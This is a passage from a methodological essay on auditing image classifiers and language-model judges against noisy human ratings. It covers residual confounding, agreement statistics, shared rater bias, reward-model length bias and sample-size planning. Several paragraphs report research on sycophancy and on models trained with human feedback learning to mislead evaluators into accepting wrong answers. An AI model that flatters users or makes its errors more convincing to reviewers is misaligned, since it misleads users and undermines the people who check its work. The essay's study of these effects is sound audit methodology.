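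Another problem arises when a supposedly spurious feature is really a second measure of the genuine one. The number of facts in an answer, for example, might be another rough indicator of its quality. Westfall and Yarkoni show that two noisy measures of the same thing are often both statistically significant, as if each had its own effect. With reliabilities of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and a sample of 300, this happens more than 65% of the time.

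They found that false positives peak at moderate reliabilities, between about 0.3 and 0.7, and become rarer when reliability is very low. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this peak to an assumption that both features have the same reliability. The peak therefore doesn't show that a poor rating is safer than a mediocre one. Under that assumption, the false coefficient in the notation above becomes rL(1 − L) / (1 − L²r²), which is zero when L is 0 or 1. At low reliabilities, the suspected feature is so noisy that the regression can't detect anything.

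Software counts words exactly, so the audit of the judge has no such protection. Zoh and colleagues prove that when the suspected feature is measured without error, a less reliable control always leaves a larger false association. They add that researchers may sometimes do better to spend money on measuring the control than the feature they care about, which in this audit means spending it on the quality ratings.

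### A check against a randomised experiment

In simulations, researchers find confounding that they built in themselves. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (Perrett and Kanopka, 2026) also tested for the problem in real data, where the answer was known from a randomised experiment.

Their simulation estimates the effect of college on income when motivation affects both. A questionnaire with 100 yes/no items measures the motivation of 1,000 people. A questionnaire this long is very reliable (roughly 0.95 by a standard calculation), but controlling for the total score left a bias of 0.05 standard deviations of income, over a third of the true effect. The two-feature formula predicts a bias of about this size. Neither more elaborate scoring nor entering all 100 answers as separate controls helped. The 95% confidence intervals from all these methods contained the true effect less than 95% of the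 time.

The real data came from an experiment by Keller and colleagues, who asked people whether they would prefer a mathematics or a vocabulary lesson and then randomly assigned them to one. Keeping only the people who got the lesson they wanted turns the experiment into an observational study, in which people who like mathematics are over-represented in the mathematics group. In the full experiment, the estimated effect of the mathematics lesson on a later test was 0.76 points. In the observational version, regressions that controlled for a 12-item pretest and for background variables such as education gave estimates of 1.19 to 1.24, and none of their 95% intervals included 0.76. A model with an explicit error term for the pretest gave 0.73. This is one dataset, so the close match may be partly luck, but the ordinary regressions overestimated the effect, as expected.

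### Audits of language-model judges

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used the same kind of regression to test whether language models favour their own writing. Nine models wrote 5,364 answers and scored their own and one another's. The regression predicted each judge's score from the average rating of three trained annotators and from whether the judge had written the answer. Authorship, like word count, is known exactly, but the annotators' average, which controls for quality, is noisy. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to favour their own answers, while Llama 3 8B appeared to mark its own down. The effects were about 0.02, on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.

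Agreement between the annotators was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single annotator, the average of three annotators' scores would have a reliability of about 0.54. Alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly all scores are high, and all three annotators agreed 81% of the time. Still, Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability in the human ratings could inflate their estimates.

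Residual confounding would make models that write better than average look biased towards themselves, and models that write worse look biased against themselves. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit that pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't, because it also appeared to favour itself despite being an older and weaker model. The results were similar when ratings from other language models replaced the human ones, but those ratings contain errors too, so we can't tell from this study how much of the 0.02 is real.

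It also tested the effect of answer length. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association practically vanished once the regression included the human ratings. That is reassuring, because a noisy control would normally leave some of the association in place. But the annotators may have overrated long answers too, which would lower the length coefficient.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, avoided the regression by comparing how often a judge voted for its own bad answer with how often it voted for another model's equally bad answer to the same question. An unsure judge will vote for bad answers fairly often whoever wrote them, but earlier audits had counted all such votes for the judge's own answers as self-preference. On one dataset, a small Qwen model seemed to prefer its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time, but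 only 4.9 percentage points of this remained after subtracting the rate for other models' answers. Across four earlier studies they reproduced, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost significance. The noise here is in the judge's votes and not in a human rating, but the error is similar because the earlier audits had not fully controlled for how hard the questions were.

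### When the noise is in the spurious feature

Suppose the auditor of the hand classifier has a precise measure of bone maturity but only hurried ratings of how conspicuous the tags are. The formulas still apply with the two features swapped. Suppose also that the classifier responds only to the tag, the two features have a correlation of 0.7, and the tag ratings have a reliability of 0.6. The tag then gets a coefficient of 0.43 and bone maturity gets 0.40, so the classifier seems to use the bones about as much as the tag even though it ignores them.

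The tag's coefficient is smaller than the 0.6 that attenuation alone would give, because controlling for bone maturity removes the tag variation correlated with it but none of the raters' error. This leaves 0.51 of the original true variance of 1, while the error variance is still 0.67, so the reliability of what remains is 0.43.

This makes a partial shortcut easy to miss. Suppose the classifier's score is bone maturity plus 0.2 times the tag's conspicuousness, plus random variation with variance 1. With exact measurements, the auditor needs about 390 films to detect the tag's effect with 80% power. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 instead, the same number of films gives 45% power, and the auditor needs about 900 films to reach 80%.

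Correcting the coefficient is fairly simple here if the auditor uses the right divisor. Dividing the expected coefficient of 0.087 by the plain reliability of 0.6 gives 0.14, while dividing by 0.43 gives the true 0.2. The second method is called regression calibration. An alternative, simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), adds several different amounts of random error to the ratings, records how the coefficient changes, and extends that trend back to zero error. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interview answers, applied SIMEX to measures produced by language-model judges, using Krippendorff's alpha to set the amount of error. Some predictors were no longer significant after the correction, but the strongest one remained the strongest by a wide margin.

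*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) compared the two methods in simulations where both were given correct information about the size of the error. The median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19% for simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX). The 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time for regression calibration and 85% of the time for SIMEX.

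Neither Spearman's correction nor plain division by the reliability can remove the false positive in the audit of the judge, because the coefficient of word count is already too large and dividing it by a number below 1 makes it larger. *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables*, which uses health data from the UK Biobank, notes that dividing by the reliability corrects for random error in the exposure but not in the confounders.

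### Corrections for a noisy control

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat true quality as an unobserved variable and the ratings as noisy indicators of it. If two people rate each answer and their errors are unrelated, the covariance between their ratings estimates the variance of true quality, and the rest of each rating's variance is error. The model estimates the effect of length while holding true quality fixed.

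They tried this on 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things, grouped into 60 types of behaviour. Both questionnaires have scales for extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, which in theory measure the same three traits. Ordinary regression still found many behaviours that both scales for a trait seemed to predict independently, while the structural model found almost none.

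The correction greatly reduces power. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a control strongly related to both the suspected feature and the outcome, and looked for the sample size that gave the structural model 80% power.

| True partial correlation | Control with reliability 1 | Control with reliability 0.8 | Control with reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
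| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

Even then, the false positive rate rose above 5% at a reliability of 0.4, though not far past 10%. Much less extra data was needed when the control was only weakly related to the other two variables. A reliability of 0.8 then required none, and one of 0.4 raised the figures to about 110, 300 and 1,000.

An auditor with only one rating per answer cannot estimate the reliability from the data. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* describes the same difficulty in a large international survey. Westfall and Yarkoni advise fitting the structural model repeatedly under different assumed reliabilities and plotting how the conclusion changes. In their data, two versions of agreeableness each predicted drug use separately only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92. The estimated reliabilities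 were 0.73 and 0.79, so the analysis did not support the claim that each mattered separately.

The plot is useful only if the range includes the true reliability. For the earlier judge that ignores length, with a correlation of 0.7 and a true reliability of 0.6, the corrected coefficient of word count would on average be as follows.

| Assumed reliability | Corrected coefficient of word count (truth: 0) |
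|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.34 |
| 0.4 | −1.32 |

Part of the false positive survives if the auditor assumes too high a reliability. If the assumed reliability is too low, the judge appears to penalise length, and the error grows quickly as the assumed value falls. The correction breaks down at an assumed reliability just below 0.4, because quality and length would have to explain more than 100% of the variance in the scores. An auditor who plotted only the range from 0.7 to 0.9 would find a positive coefficient on length and might call the result robust. Using several raters does not rule out this mistake, because errors they share inflate the estimated reliability.

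In a blog post about Westfall and Yarkoni's paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that a Bayesian analysis can also account for measurement error by including a model of it in the posterior distribution, which combines prior assumptions with the data. Yarkoni replied that this works, but that it is still surprisingly hard to draw conclusions about separate effects.

Even an auditor who specifies the rating's error correctly can go wrong by giving true quality the same prior distribution for long and short answers. The model then pulls noisy ratings towards the average for all answers instead of the average for answers of that length. In the example, the coefficient of word count would stay at 0.40. Perrett and Kanopka's model avoids this because it has three linked parts: one for how the trait produces the questionnaire answers, one for how it affects who gets the treatment, and one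 for the outcome. In their simulation it was unbiased, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. However, the simulated data followed the linear relationships that the model assumed, and they warn that unmodelled curves or interactions would bring back the bias.

Without human ratings, the result depends on the prior. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined a common method that uses a judge's own pairwise choices to estimate both the quality of answers and the judge's preference for elaborate ones. They prove that the choices determine only the sum of the two, so every way of splitting it between quality and elaborateness fits the data equally well. In 48 sets of real judgments, using 26 times as many comparisons provided no further information about the split.

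The method still returns an answer, because its prior assumes that quality and elaborateness are unrelated. In simulations, the correction helped when the two were weakly correlated and did harm once the correlation passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. The data could settle the question only when the same content appeared in both a terse and an elaborate version, so that style changed while quality stayed the same. Perrett and Kanopka likewise prefer random assignment to their own statistical correction where possible, because random assignment removes the need to measure the confounder.

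## How much annotators disagree, and when they make the same mistake

The corrections for noisy ratings all require an estimate of reliability. Auditors usually get one by having several people judge the same items and measuring how well they agree. But studies report agreement using different statistics, and only some of these can go into the attenuation formula. None of them can detect an error that all the raters share.

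### Statistics that measure agreement

Two raters who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters check whether the hand classifier's age band is wrong. Each has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the classifier is wrong on half the films, the raters agree on 75% of them. Each flags 45% of the films, so they would agree on 50.5% by chance (0.45² + 0.55²), and kappa is 0.49. If the classifier is wrong on only 10% of the films, the raters agree on 81%, but chance agreement rises to 72% and kappa falls to 0.31. The raters' sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but the films vary less in whether the classifier is wrong, so a smaller share of the variation in the raters' answers reflects real differences between films.

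Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For larger groups, *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) recommends Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to any fixed number of raters per item. Alpha also copes with missing ratings, and on a numerical scale it can treat a 3 and a 4 as closer than a 3 and a 7. *PsyAgent* (2026), a study of chatbots that imitate personalities, gives its formula:

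alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability directly. Its versions differ, among other things, in whether they estimate the reliability of a single rating or of an average over raters. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports ICC(3,1) for one rating and ICC(3,3) for the mean of three.

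The auditor also has to choose whether to count a rater's strictness as a source of error. A "consistency" ICC excludes constant differences in strictness, while an "absolute agreement" ICC includes them. If the same three people rate every film, a strict rater lowers every average equally, which doesn't affect a correlation, so consistency is the right version. If different people rate different films, some films score lower only because they got a strict rater, so the auditor needs absolute agreement.

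*Beyond Recall* (2026) used five language models, rather than people, as judges. Any two of them ranked the items in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.93, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.66 because some judges gave higher scores than others. Krippendorff treats 0.8 as high reliability and 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value. If every judge scores every item, those differences in scoring level don't weaken a correlation, so putting 0.66 into the attenuation formula would correct for too much error.

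An ICC can therefore be used as the reliability if its version matches the ratings being analyzed. Alpha for numerical ratings is close to the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rating, so it can also be used. For yes/no labels, if the raters are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, kappa equals the squared correlation between one rater's labels and the truth, so it can be used in the formula for correlations. A difference between two groups is still multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the example with half the films wrong, that is 0.7, about the square root of kappa. Kappa for three or more unordered categories, such as "main object", "separate object" and "background", is not a share of variance, so it does not belong in the formula.

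### Averaging several raters

Averaging the ratings of k people leaves the true variance unchanged and divides the variance of their independent errors by k. If one rating has a reliability of R, the average therefore has a reliability of

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. In the earlier audit of self-preference, it converted an alpha of 0.28 for one annotator into a reliability of 0.54 for the average of three.

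For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) paid 46 contractors, each with a degree in the relevant subject, to grade from 0 to 4 how well documents answered a search query. They gave 7,080 grades to 2,268 documents, or about three per document. Alpha for one grade was 0.571, from which the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.80 for the mean of three. The reported ICC for the panel means was 0.802, which closely matches the prediction.

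The match mainly confirms that alpha is close to a single-rating ICC, because both figures come from the same grades and an ICC for an average is itself the Spearman-Brown value of the ICC for one rating. Checking whether new raters reproduce the averages is a harder test. Schmidt and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.773 between the panel's averages and those of a second, independent panel. Two panels with reliabilities of 0.80 should correlate at about 0.80, so the prediction was slightly too high.

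The formula can also be used to estimate the reliability of a single rating from that of an average. *PsyAgent* reports ICCs of 0.56 to 0.61 for chatbots' fidelity to three personality traits, but these describe averages, apparently over three raters. A single rating would have a reliability of only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.571 for document grades.

### How reliable recent human judgments are

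People often disagree about which of two answers is better. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators judged pairs of chatbot answers from an existing dataset and matched its original labels 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs. If the experts are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, each picks the better report about 83% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) ranged from 0.50 for law and regulation to 0.35 for the arts. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), an annotator's choice matched the consensus of the others 66.2% of the time.

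Grades for a defined quality can be much more consistent. For *SurveyReview* (2026), two annotators graded survey articles on structure, readability, comprehensiveness and how critical the articles were. The annotators disagreed on 70 of 280 grades, and 48 of those disagreements were by a single level.

The last column of the table applies the Spearman-Brown formula, except for the personality ratings, where it gives the published figure.

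| Study | What people judged | Reliability, one rater | Reliability, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JudgmentBench* | Preference, as wins per output | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| *Tracing How Annotators Think* | Preference between chatbot answers | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| *PsyAgent* | Fidelity to a personality trait | 0.30–0.34 | 0.56–0.61 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Experts' preference between reports | 0.43 | 0.69 |
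| *PsyAgent* | Preference between dialogues | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Graduates' grades for relevance | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* | Reasoning and perspective in student reflections | 0.68–0.72 | 0.86–0.89 |
| *SurveyReview* | Quality of survey articles | 0.74 | 0.90 |

As calculated earlier, an auditor needs about four times as many items at a reliability of 0.25 as with perfect ratings. An audit that relies on one preference vote per item is therefore likely to have low power unless it includes many items.

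The rows are only roughly comparable. The *JudgmentBench* figure is a coarse measure that treats each task and quality level as an item and counts how often each output won its two comparisons. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* describes an earlier study that calculated kappa only on the sentences on which most crowd workers agreed. Dropping the hard items raises agreement, but an auditor still has to judge them. The figures of 0.68 and 0.72 come from an unfiltered set of texts.

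### Crowd verdicts on spurious features

The largest collection of human verdicts on whether features are genuine or spurious covers ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each feature is a unit in the second-to-last layer of an image network and responds to some visual pattern. Workers judge a feature in relation to one class, because the same pattern can be genuine for one class and spurious for another. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit that responds to flowers, which is genuine for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

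In the study described earlier, Singla and Feizi began with 232 classes, chosen because they were especially easy or hard for models to classify. For each class they took the five features that contributed most to the network's score. Each worker saw five images with the feature highlighted, versions that exaggerated the pattern, the name and definition of the class, links to Wikipedia and three typical photographs. Workers gave a reason for their verdict and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A feature counted as spurious if at least three of the five workers placed it in a separate object or the background.

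Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, repeated this for the other 768 classes. Crowd workers labeled 468 of the 3,840 new class-feature pairs as spurious, in addition to the earlier 160. The merged dataset lists 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000, two more than the sum of those counts. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15.

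The total of 12.6% is not an estimate of how common spurious features are in the network as a whole. In the first study, the features ranked fourth and fifth were spurious more often than those ranked higher, so examining features beyond the top five would probably have revealed more spurious ones. The method also misses features that have no location in the image.

In a separate group of tasks, Singla and colleagues tested whether each feature's heatmaps kept highlighting the same thing. For each class-feature pair, they took the 260 images of the class that activated the feature most and showed workers 15 of them, in three panels from strong to weak activation. Workers said whether the highlighted pattern was the same within and across the panels. A majority said yes for 4,216 of the 4,370 genuine features (96.5%) and 547 of the 630 spurious ones (86.8%). In the first study, which used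 the top 65 images and compared only the strongest five with the weakest five, 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%) passed.

These rates measure whether the heatmaps stay on the same pattern, so that a verdict based on five images can be extended to hundreds more. A pair can pass even if the verdict is wrong. If the workers had wrongly called a fish's fin part of the background, for example, the pair would pass as long as every heatmap highlighted the fin. For the 83 spurious features that failed, the heatmaps may highlight something other than the spurious pattern in some images, which could mislead an auditor who uses them to locate it.

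People have also judged whether individual words are shortcuts. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used software to find candidate words for human annotators to check. Each candidate strongly affected a review classifier on one dataset but mattered less on others, and replacing it with a synonym changed the classifier's answers. The software's list for film reviews includes "recycled". One annotator might call this a shortcut because the word is unrelated to quality in most contexts, while another might object that a recycled plot is a real fault in a film.

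### Errors and differences of opinion

The two annotators who disagree about "recycled" may both be answering carefully. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate such differences of opinion from error. In their framework, a label depends on the following:

- the meaning that most people would give the item
- the rater's own stable interpretation of it
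- the difficulty of the item, which can mislead everyone
- the rater's general tendencies, such as strictness or lack of expertise
- passing influences, such as tiredness.

Disagreement between raters is a difference of opinion only when it comes from their stable interpretations. Two people may have different thresholds for calling "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and each will stand by their answer when they see the sentence again. By contrast, a tired rater who misreads the sentence will probably reject their own answer later. In another example, two fact-checkers agree on the wrong label, marking the claim that a study proves coffee cures depression as "unverifiable" when it is false.

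Chew and colleagues tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers in writing. Two months later, they judged everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

The results depend on which label is treated as correct. If it is the consensus label, errors vary more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). Ambiguous items have about nine times the odds of an error, but this is partly circular because ambiguity was measured from the same annotations. If the correct label is the one each annotator later stood by, the standard deviation is only 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the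 disagreement reflects stable differences in interpretation. The estimates of variation between annotators are rough because there were only four annotators.

They also warn that stable agreement between two people does not prove a shared point of view, because both might rely on the same rule of thumb, such as counting the words the two sentences share. Language models use the same cue as a shortcut on this task. Someone who uses it consistently may well stand by the answer two months later, so asking again will catch careless slips but not a mistaken rule.

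Whether an auditor should treat differences of opinion as error depends on the question. If the question is whether a chatbot's scores follow the average user's preferences, personal taste behaves like random error, and averaging over a representative group of users removes it. But a correlation corrected for differences in taste estimates agreement with the average opinion, which few users may hold. If the question is whether a mark on an X-ray is relevant to estimating a child's age, the majority can be wrong, and one radiologist's judgment may be more useful than those of five crowd workers.

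Many features fall between these cases. Singla and colleagues point out that a flame is not part of a matchstick but is good evidence of one, and can be so bright that it hides the stick. They asked workers whether a pattern belonged to the object, so a flame was spurious by definition. Workers might have voted differently if they had been asked whether it was fair to use the flame.

### Why averaging does not remove shared error

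The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that

rating = truth + shared bias + individual error

where the three parts are unrelated and have variances of 1, 0.5 and 1.5. The shared bias differs from item to item but is the same for every rater. For two raters, the bias looks exactly like a real difference between items, so agreement counts it as true variance. The reliability estimated from agreement among k raters is

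(1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 1.5/k)

while the share of variance that comes from the truth is

1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1.5/k)

| Raters per item | Reliability estimated from agreement | Reliability against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.67 |

Adding raters brings the reliability of their average rating close to 1, but the share of its variance that reflects the true values can never exceed 0.67, because averaging doesn't remove a bias the raters share. If that bias is unrelated to everything else in the audit, a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.23 with ten raters. Spearman's correction with the reliability of 0.91 raises it only to 0.24, because the correction counts the shared bias as part of the true score.

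Majority votes have the same weakness. Suppose five workers label each of 1,000 features, 120 of which are spurious, and each worker has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority flags 113 of the spurious features and about 8 of the 880 genuine ones. If 5% of the genuine features look like background to everyone, the majority flags those 44 as well, and about 31% of the features it flags are genuine. The votes on those 44 are unanimous, so checking only the split votes would not find them.

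A bias related to the spurious feature is more damaging still. Consider again the language model that judges answers, and suppose that human raters all overrate long answers. Let the shared bias be 0.71 times the standardised word count, which gives it a variance of 0.5, and let the auditor average so many raters that individual error disappears. The rating is then quality plus 0.71 times length. For a judge that scores quality alone, this means

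judge's score = rating − 0.71 × length

When raters favour longer answers, regressing a judge's scores on ratings and length makes a sound judge appear to penalise length. A judge that favours length as much as the raters do gives scores identical to their ratings, so its coefficient for length is zero and it passes the audit. Both results hold however closely length and quality are related.

Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, found signs of shared bias in ratings of classroom teaching, a task on which even experts agree poorly. By the usual measures, models trained to reproduce the experts' ratings appeared to outperform people. After accounting for unreliable labels, Hardy found that the models used spurious correlations and that both the models and the human raters had nonrandom racial biases. Hardy also estimated that adding GPT labels to human ones would make the ratings worse, but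 that encoder models could cut human costs by 80% on some tasks while reducing bias.

### The preference for long and agreeable answers

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns from raters' choices between answers to predict which answer people would prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters share a preference, the reward model can learn it, and the chatbot can then learn it from the reward model.

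Length is the best-known example. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used a public dataset of human choices from Anthropic, with about 5,000 test pairs. People had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the pairs, so a reward model that always favored the longer answer would be right on those pairs. To remove this shortcut, the researchers trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trained the reward model to be uncorrelated with those predictions while still fitting people's choices. Its accuracy fell on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer and rose where they had chosen the shorter one.

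*JudgmentBench* found that differences in word count, sentence length, readability scores, and the number of headings and list items could partly predict which output people preferred.

Raters can also favour answers that agree with the user, a bias called sycophancy when models learn it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistaken belief over a correct one, and that models trained on human preferences did the same. An auditor who measures a chatbot against such preferences will therefore give it credit for some sycophantic answers.

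But a preference for length can be legitimate, because a longer answer may cover more of the question, include a needed warning, show the steps of a calculation or give detail the user wants. The 58% could arise if raters judged quality perfectly and better answers were slightly longer on average. Zhao and colleagues also found that the reward rose steeply with length among short answers, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest. That would make sense if longer answers were often more complete, though it could also mean that raters lose patience with very long ones.

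Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, accept that an answer's length is partly informative about its quality, but show that penalising length can do harm. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for every token, the unit of text a language model processes. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice results did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

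They attribute this to training pressure moving from length to confidence, which the reward model also favoured. They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The auditor has to examine the answers that the chatbot produces after training. They reviewed 30 published corrections for such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had succeeded.

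An auditor can't determine from human preferences alone how much of a preference for longer responses is error. Comparing terse and elaborate versions of the same content, as Xu and colleagues did for language-model judges, isolates the part of that preference that doesn't depend on content. Even that part isn't necessarily all error, because some readers may reasonably find the elaborate version clearer.

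### Flaws that people look at and miss

Raters also make the same mistakes when a flaw is hard for everyone to see. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, showed 59 people photographs, some edited with an AI tool, and asked whether each one had been modified. The study used participants' webcams to track where they looked. In one picture, the tool had replaced a dog with either a cat or a toaster.

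Participants looked at the edited area in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials with an edited photograph, but the analysis counts only 841 correct answers, so they missed the edit in at least 540 (39%) of the trials in which they looked at it. Larger edits attracted more gaze in total, but whether participants recognised an edit depended mainly on whether it was plausible. Once someone had looked at an edit, the odds of missing it were roughly half as high for an implausible one, such as the toaster, as for a plausible one. The webcams were imprecise, and the statistical model did not allow for other differences between photographs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

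Annotators tend to make such mistakes together because the plausibility comes from the photograph rather than the viewer. Ten people who look at a convincing cat will tend to make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like reliability. Expertise does not fully protect against this. Deng cites an experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues in which 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted, though many of them had looked straight at it.

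Raters' confidence may not identify their mistakes either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, failed a visible check, or contained a defect that passed every check. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread evidence of the fault. An auditor who discards answers raters were unsure of would keep many of these mistakes.

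Training a model on people's approval could make the problem worse, since an answer that hides its mistakes earns the same approval as a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this by giving people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer to a reading-comprehension question or programming problem was correct. They compared models before and after training on human feedback. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

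The participants had little time, and the models are now old, so the effect may differ in size for careful reviewers or current systems. But an auditor cannot assume that raters' accuracy on one model carries over to the next. If training has made the second model's mistakes more convincing, the same raters will detect them with lower sensitivity, and the second model may look better than the first even if it is wrong just as often.

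## How many items and raters an audit needs

An auditor who knows roughly how often raters err can calculate how large an audit has to be. Suppose the hand classifier is right on 80% of films that carry the tag and 70% of films that don't. To detect a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, the auditor needs this many films in each group:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

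With accuracies of 80% and 70%, this gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 291 films per group. That assumes raters always judge correctly whether an answer is right. If they misjudge 15% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, the measured accuracies are 71% (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15) and 64%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, and the auditor needs about 699 films per group.

| Verdicts that raters get wrong | Measured gap | Films per group for 80% power | Power with 291 per group |
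|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 291 | 80% |
| 5% | 9 points | 383 | 69% |
| 10% | 8 points | 512 | 56% |
| 15% | 7 points | 699 | 44% |
| 20% | 6 points | 989 | 33% |
| 30% | 4 points | 2,351 | 17% |

The auditor needs far fewer films if each one can appear both with and without the tag. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) gives the reason in the case of comparing two models: different sets of items also differ in difficulty, while a shared set allows a paired test. Let d be the share of films on which the classifier is right in one version and wrong in the other, and g the gap in accuracy. The number of films is then

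n = (1.960 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − g²))² / g²

If removing the tag turns 11% of answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, d is 0.12, g is 0.10, and 92 films are enough. If raters' mistakes reverse the verdicts on both versions of 15% of the films, the number needed rises to 190.

### Items that are not independent

These formulas treat every film as a separate piece of evidence. Five films of the same child are worth less than five films of different children, because the classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by the design effect:

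design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Here m is the number of items in each cluster, and the correlation is between items in the same cluster. With five films per child and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the required sample rises from 291 to 524 films per group.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) used this correction to plan a check on an AI judge that decided whether a medical chatbot had given in to a user's false claim. Two people labelled a sample of the same replies. The check needed the equivalent of 173 independent replies labelled by one rater. With 48 replies to each medical question and an assumed correlation of 0.05 between replies to the same question, the design effect was 3.35, which raised the requirement to about 580 replies. Having two raters reduced that by a quarter, to about 435, and the study used 480 replies to ten questions.

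The answer depends heavily on the correlation of 0.05. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 10.4, and the same plan would need about 28 questions instead of ten. More replies to the same ten questions would not compensate, because even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as 50 independent replies (10 / 0.2). The study's main results show how much questions can matter. When the user challenged an earlier answer, the odds of giving in were about 16 times the average for a question one standard deviation above the mean, compared with 5.6 times for a model one standard deviation above the mean.

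Verdicts from the same rater also form a cluster. If each rater judges 50 films from one group, and differences in strictness produce a correlation of only 0.02 between one rater's verdicts, the design effect is 1.98, which nearly halves the effective sample size. An auditor can avoid most of this loss by giving every rater an equal mix of tagged and untagged films, since a strict rater then lowers both groups' scores.

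### More items or more raters

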